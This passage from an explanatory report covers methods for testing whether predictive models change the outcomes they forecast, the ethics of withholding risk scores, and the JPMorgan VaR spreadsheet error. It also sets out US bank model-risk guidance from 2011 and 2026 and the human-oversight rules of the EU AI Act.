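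Of the charts that corrected for treatment, those that checked for extreme estimates were consistently the best at detecting the change. They do not divide by the chance of treatment, so they avoid the problems that very small chances cause. When they use ordinary records, they still assume that the records contain every reason for treating a patient. Their alarms are also harder to interpret, and can be set off by an error that was present in a small group from the start.

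Randomizing follow-up sped up detection when the risk changed for patients who got an appointment, because fewer patients got one when staff decided. It slowed detection when the risk changed for the other patients. With ordinary records, the hospital can use the charts for the first two standards only after a period following launch in which it learns how staff choose whom to treat, and nobody monitors the model during that time.

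### Randomizing predictions before a model exists

All these methods require a model that has already been built. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, July 2026) proposes a way to find out earlier whether predictions will change outcomes. While collecting the data, an institution gives each case a "yes" or "no" prediction by coin toss, lets people act on it and records what happens. If outcomes differ between the "yes" and "no" cases by more than chance would explain, predictions change outcomes in this setting, and the institution knows before training a model that ordinary accuracy tests will mislead.

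The number of cases needed depends on how strongly predictions change outcomes. If a₀ and a₁ are the shares with the outcome after a "no" and a "yes", and the test uses the usual 5% significance level, the formula for each group is

N = 3.841 × [2(a₀ + a₁) − (a₀ + a₁)²] / [2(a₀ − a₁)²]

The formula gives 144 cases per group if the outcome occurs in 20% of cases after a "no" and 30% after a "yes", and about 12,500 if the shares are 20% and 21%. These figures are too low for planning, because the average result at that size only just reaches significance, so the test would miss the effect about half the time. A test with an 80% chance of finding the effect needs about twice as many cases.

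Gower-Winter and Krempl tested the method mainly on six real datasets, including records of diabetes, breast cancer and loans, to which they added simulated effects of predictions. They also used one dataset with real effects, from the fashion website ZOZOTOWN. The site had randomly placed recommended clothes on the left, centre or right of the page, and they treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. The method detected an effect of position on clicks in the men's section but not in the women's. The effect was so small that the method detected it in only 52% of samples of 100,000.

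A clothing recommendation is a weak stand-in for a prediction of death or crime. In a hospital, the method would require giving doctors random forecasts and letting them act on some that are false. This is harder to defend than giving them no forecast, because a false forecast may lead a doctor to abandon the medical judgement they would otherwise rely on. The method also compares averages, so it can miss the effects of predictions that help half the patients and harm the other half. It seems best suited to settings where a wrong prediction does little damage. Gower-Winter and Krempl themselves suggest that when a model's effects are subtle and such tests are unethical, it may be wrong to deploy the model unless another method can detect those effects.

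### Whether it is right to withhold a score

A hold-out group and a randomized trial both withhold the model's score from some people to benefit others. Chislett and colleagues set out the objections. A doctor with a useful score should use it for the patient at hand. Patients who do not know they are in a hold-out group would reasonably expect the doctor to use every available tool, and may lose trust in the health service if they find out that their score was withheld.

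The argument for a hold-out group is that going without one also harms people. The institution must then either never update its model or update it on records the model has distorted, and both eventually give everyone worse scores. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues go further and argue that it can be unethical not to use a hold-out group.

Asking patients for consent does not solve the problem, because volunteers differ from other patients and a model trained on them would predict badly for everyone else. Holding out whole hospitals or regions treats patients in the same place alike, but it makes care depend on where people live, and a few regions may not represent the country. Choosing individuals at random gives the best data, but it has to be done without their consent. In Britain, doctors do not need a patient's consent to use a score, so it is less clear why they should need consent not to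 use one.

Chislett and colleagues consider a hold-out group defensible for Scotland's score, which predicts emergency admission within a year, because such an admission is rarely imminent and doctors weigh the score as one small factor among many. They say a hold-out group for Epic's sepsis alert would be "a gross violation of widely accepted clinical research ethics", because a missed case can kill within hours and the patients are too ill to consent.

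The verdict on sepsis depends on the alert being good for patients, which Chislett and colleagues assume of the models they discuss. They argue that a score is either better than ordinary care, so withholding it does harm, or no better, so there is no reason to use it. But for many models in use, nobody knows which is true. In Michigan, Epic's first sepsis model did no better than random checks before doctors had begun to act. Withholding it there would probably have done patients little harm, and might have spared nurses thousands of false alarms. Researchers elsewhere randomly withheld a sepsis warning from some emergency patients, and their trial produced some of the best evidence that such a warning speeds up treatment.

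The objection to withholding a model is therefore strong only after a good trial has shown a benefit. An institution that cannot give a new model to everyone at once can introduce it in random order, as in Wales, and compare those who have it with those still waiting, at almost no extra cost. The Spanish researchers who ruled out a control group were thinking of one in which women had no police protection. Officers could instead protect a randomly chosen group of women using their own judgement without a score, though the ministry would need good reason to believe that this was not more dangerous than using the score.

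### Matching the method to the question

The table lists what each method can answer and what researchers have tried it on in the cases above.

| Method | Question it answers | What it needs | Tried on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Does the model predict well here, under present care? | Scores hidden from staff, and time for outcomes to appear | Real patients at three Boston-area hospitals |
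| Hold-out group | What is the risk under ordinary care without the model, so that it can be updated safely? | Some people going without a score at each update | Published rates and synthetic data on pre-eclampsia |
| Randomized display | Do outcomes improve when decision-makers see the score? | A random draw and many cases | Real defendants in Wisconsin and real patients in Wales |
| Comparison at a cut-off | Does a higher risk label help people near the line? | A fixed line, and many cases close to it | Real students in Wisconsin |
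| Reweighting | Were the predictions right about what would happen without treatment? | Some untreated cases of every kind, and a record of every reason for treating | Simulated patients, as part of monitoring |
| Monitoring under intervention | Has the model become worse since its launch? | A standard for the model, and correction for who gets treated | Simulated patients |
| Randomized predictions | Will predictions change outcomes at all? | People acting on random predictions | Simulated effects in six real datasets, and real clicks on a shopping site |

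## Rules on who answers for a model: US banks and the EU AI Act

Most of the institutions described so far could choose whether to test their models. American banks have had written guidance on testing them since at least 2000, and in 2011 regulators extended it to cover how banks build, use and govern models. The European Union has since passed a law that also covers the person who sees a model's output and can reject it.

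### The 2011 guidance

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, jointly issued their guidance on model risk in April 2011. Bankers know it as SR 11-7, the number of the Federal Reserve's covering letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). The regulators named two main sources of model risk. A model may contain fundamental errors that make its outputs inaccurate for their purpose, or people may use a model wrongly or misunderstand its limits, so that even a sound model can do harm. A pneumonia model that correctly predicts deaths under hospital care carries the second kind of risk if a doctor uses it to decide who can stay at home.

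The regulators told banks to do the following:

- Keep an inventory of models in use, in development or recently retired.
- Have people who neither built nor use a model, and have no stake in the verdict, check its inputs, calculations and reports. This applies equally to models bought from a vendor.
- Keep checking after launch, review each model at least once a year, and compare its forecasts with what happened.
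- Tell senior managers when a model cannot be tested properly, and then restrict its use, adjust its output or rely on other methods as well.

The guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get them fixed. According to the Federal Reserve, this depends on incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer has the wrong incentives if their bonus depends on the traders' profits, lacks competence if they cannot follow the mathematics, and has no influence if managers can ignore their objections. If STAT's account is right, naviHealth's coordinators could often see that a forecast was too short, but they had neither the incentive nor the influence to act on it.

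### JPMorgan's new risk model

Nine months after the guidance appeared, JPMorgan Chase began using a new model in its chief investment office, which invested deposits the bank had not lent out. The office's traders in London held a large portfolio of credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default on their debts.

The office measured the portfolio's risk by its value at risk, or VaR. At the 95% level, this is the daily loss that a portfolio should exceed on only one trading day in 20. A portfolio with a VaR of $100 million should lose more than that on about 12 of the 250 trading days in a year, but VaR does not measure how much more.

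Two investigations reconstructed what happened. A task force of the bank's managers reported in January 2013. In March, the Senate subcommittee that would later investigate naviHealth published *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*.

In January 2012 the whole bank's VaR exceeded its $125 million limit on four consecutive days, mainly because of the London portfolio. Senior executives temporarily raised the limit. The traders had complained that the existing model overstated their risk, and a mathematician in the office who had never built a VaR model was working on a replacement. His colleagues pressed the bank's Model Review Group, its independent validators, to approve it quickly. The task force found some evidence that the group hurried as a result and may have been more willing to overlook flaws.

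The reviewers knew about some of the flaws when they approved the model. The calculation ran through a series of spreadsheets, and staff copied and pasted data from one to the next by hand. The reviewers approved the model on the understanding that the office would automate this process, which it never did. They did little testing against past results, and they did not compare the new model's figures with the old one's because they assumed a more sophisticated model would be more accurate.

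The group approved the model on 30 January. For the same positions, the office's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million. The traders then kept buying, and the portfolio's net size grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion at the end of March.

The bank reported an average VaR of $67 million for the office in the first quarter without disclosing that it had changed models. In May it went back to the old model and restated the figure as $129 million. By the end of 2012 the portfolio had lost at least $6.2 billion.

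### The error in the formula

When the bank reviewed the new model, it found several mistakes. According to the task force's report, as quoted by the podcast Dear Analyst, the most significant was an operational error in calculating relative changes in hazard rates and correlation estimates. A hazard rate measures how likely a company is to default at a given moment. The spreadsheet divided each change by the sum of the old and new values, but the mathematician had meant to divide it by their average.

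Suppose a hazard rate rises from 2.0% to 2.2%. Dividing the change, 0.2, by the average of the two rates, 2.1, gives a relative change of 9.5%. Dividing it by their sum, 4.2, gives 4.8%. The sum of two numbers is always twice their average, so mistakenly dividing by the sum halves every relative change and makes the market look half as volatile as it is.

The task force could not establish how much the error contributed to the VaR falling by half. The error may not have affected every contract, and changes in the correlations would have offset part of its effect. The office also wanted the new model because it expected lower figures from it.

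Comparing forecasts with outcomes, as the 2011 guidance recommends, can expose an error of this size quickly. If daily gains and losses follow a bell curve centred on zero, losses should exceed a correct VaR on about 3 of 60 trading days, and a VaR half that size on about 12. But the test depends on accurate records of daily losses, and the traders whose risk the model was meant to measure were valuing their own positions at prices that understated their losses. The bank later cut its first-quarter income by $660 million before tax to correct this.

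### Whether a correct formula would have prevented the loss

It probably would not have done so alone. Under the old model, the bank had exceeded its limit in January, and executives responded by raising the limit. The office breached its risk limits and warning levels more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012, according to the Senate report. A higher VaR would have added to warnings that managers were already ignoring.

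One of those warnings came from another model, the bank's "comprehensive risk measure". Early in 2012 it estimated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion over a year in extreme conditions. A senior risk manager in the office dismissed the result as "garbage". The estimate was close to the actual loss partly by luck, since the measure describes an extreme year rather than the expected one. Staff in the office accepted, on thin evidence, a model that made the portfolio look safer and rejected one that made it look dangerous. Automation bias does not describe this well, because they trusted a model only when its answer suited them.

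The eventual loss was about 48 times even the restated VaR of $129 million. VaR estimates the loss on an ordinary bad day, while these losses built up over months in positions too large for the traders to sell without driving prices against themselves. Using a one-day figure as the main evidence that such a portfolio was safe would be misuse under the 2011 guidance, even if every formula were right.

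The model error still did harm. It helped bring the office back under its limit when the traders wanted to expand, and it misled investors for about a month. The low figure may also have become less accurate as a result, because a trader with room under a limit can take more risk. But a reviewer who had run both models on the same positions and asked why the risk figure had halved could have stopped the model before anyone used it. A good formula, however, could not have made up for reviewers who gave way.

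The bank's task force found that some risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge the office, that the office's risk committee met infrequently, and that its new chief risk officer was still learning the job while the traders built up their positions. JPMorgan Chase announced in its *Form 8-K* (2013), a filing to investors, that it had replaced the managers responsible and taken back as much of their pay as its rules allowed. Its directors asked for regular reports on significant model risk and on breaches of limits, and for a say in hiring and firing the bank's chief risk officer. They set chief executive Jamie Dimon's pay for 2012 at $11.5 million, down from $23 million the year before, partly because he bore ultimate responsibility for the failures. In September 2013 the bank agreed to pay about $920 million in penalties to American and British regulators.

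### The 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) withdrew the 2011 guidance and issued a shorter text, SR 26-2. They based the change on fifteen years of supervisory experience, feedback from banks and advances in modelling, according to the covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), and the text itself, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. They wanted each bank to match its effort to the risk its own models pose.

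| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All supervised banks, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets |
| What counts as a model | Any quantitative method based on statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory | Only "complex" methods based on statistical, economic or financial theory |
| Harm counted as model risk | Financial loss, poor decisions, damaged reputation | Adverse financial consequences |
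| Review of each model | At least once a year | As often as the model's purpose and changes warrant |
| Validators | Generally staff with no role or stake in the model | Anyone able to review it rigorously, wherever they sit in the bank |
| Effective challenge needs | Incentives, competence, influence | Expertise, independence, standing |

Smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models may still need the guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that the agency told community banks in 2025 that the old guidance did not require them to validate models every year.

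The agencies also state that a bank will face no supervisory criticism for failing to follow the new guidance. Examiners can still act if poor management of model risk breaks a law or amounts to an unsafe practice, but that may be hard to show before a loss. When JPMorgan's reviewers approved the new VaR model, an examiner could have seen only a missing comparison and a promise to automate some spreadsheets. An examiner allowed to criticize the bank for skipping a step could have intervened then, without having to show that the bank was unsafe.

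There is a reasonable case for the change. Reviewing a harmless model every year takes experts away from dangerous ones, and JPMorgan approved a bad model even though it had an independent review group and an approval procedure. The agencies kept the idea of effective challenge, which JPMorgan's review had lacked. They also warn that even an accurate model carries high risk if people misuse it.

Two of the new provisions look weaker when applied to the JPMorgan case. A bank may use a model before validation is finished if there is an urgent business need, provided it watches the model more closely and tells those affected about its limits. The London traders would have claimed such a need. The agencies also exclude "simple arithmetic calculations, such as those found within spreadsheets", from their definition of a model. JPMorgan's VaR model would still have counted because it rested on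 statistical theory. But the error was in simple spreadsheet arithmetic, and a bank that left its supporting spreadsheets out of the review could miss a similar one. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) describes such errors as a well-known hazard, since users mistype data and formulas and add new mistakes as a file circulates.

The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself, because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". It still covers a neural network that predicts loan defaults, but not a language model that reads an application and recommends a decision, although the two may do the same job. According to the 2011 letter, complexity and uncertain inputs both raise model risk, so the exclusion removes some of the models that most need challenge. The agencies might reply that methods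 for testing numerical forecasts suit chatbots badly and that detailed advice would soon be obsolete. They left banks to govern these systems through their general risk management. The OCC announced on the same day that the agencies planned to ask publicly for information on how banks use AI, including the excluded systems.

Both versions of the guidance mainly protect the bank. If a credit model wrongly rejects reliable borrowers, the bank loses some profit and may break anti-discrimination law, but the agencies' current definition of model risk leaves out the applicants' losses. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models. The 2026 text recommends comparing forecasts with outcomes but does not mention that a decision can change the outcome or hide it. For example, a bank cannot see whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid.

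### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding and aims to protect the people whom AI systems affect. Apart from outright bans, its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" uses, which include judging creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, triaging emergency patients and assessing a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime.

Under Article 14, the company that supplies a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be enabled, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

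1. Understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions.
2. Remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much.
3. Interpret the output correctly.
4. Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
5. Interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure.

Article 26 also requires the institution that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. A breach can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

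The EU AI Act names automation bias, which is unusual in law and goes further than Medicare's rule that an algorithm may not decide coverage alone. If a system keeps learning after release, Article 15 also requires its supplier to reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs feed back into its future inputs. The American bank guidance does not cover this risk. It is unclear whether a model that its owner retrains from time to time, as hospitals do with Epic's sepsis alert, counts as one that keeps learning.

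It is also uncertain whether the Act covers simple scores. Spain's VioGén assesses a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime, a use the Act lists as high-risk. But the Act defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its outputs, and excludes software that only follows rules written by people. VioGén adds up fixed weights, though its designers derived most of them from data. If it falls outside the definition, Article 14 would not protect officers against deferring too much to its scores, although the danger is the same.

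Under the original timetable, these duties were to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were not ready. Under the proposal, the duties would apply by 2 December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and by 2 August 2028 at the latest for products. The original Act allowed until August 2030 for systems that public authorities were already using.

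### What awareness can and cannot correct

Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier criticize the approach in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025). They argue that automation bias comes partly from a system's design and the setting in which people use it, and that making overseers aware of the bias does not remove those causes. The burden is also uneven, because the Act places the awareness requirement on the supplier, who does not control the overseer's workload, deadlines or targets. And a regulator would struggle to prove that an overseer was not aware enough.

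Many doctors and radiologists in the experiments followed wrong advice despite training and feedback, which supports part of this criticism. Awareness would help even less where an employer punishes disagreement, as naviHealth reportedly did.

Article 26 partly addresses this, if courts and regulators read it broadly. Someone who loses their job for overriding a system arguably lacks the "authority" that the deployer must give them, whatever their job description. An officer with 100 cases arguably lacks the necessary support. On this reading, the Act covers the institution's conduct as well as the overseer's state of mind. But a deployer could argue that it has complied once it has trained its staff and given them a button that rejects the score. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum time for each case or forbid a target for agreeing with the system.

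Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government, makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. The policies can make matters worse, because an agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the human in charge, who takes the blame when it fails. Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its staff can oversee it as intended. The public or its representatives would then review that case before the agency goes ahead.

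Some of the evidence shows that Green's conclusion about people's abilities is too sweeping. Senior trainee radiologists recognized bad risk estimates in their own field, and the judge in Dane County did better alone than the recommendations would have. But Green's proposal does not depend on that conclusion. It would let an agency rely on overseers only where a trial shows that they catch errors. JPMorgan's validators had the competence and the formal power to reject the VaR model, and they would probably have passed a test of whether they could spot a flawed spreadsheet. To be informative, the test would have had to include traders pressing them for an answer.
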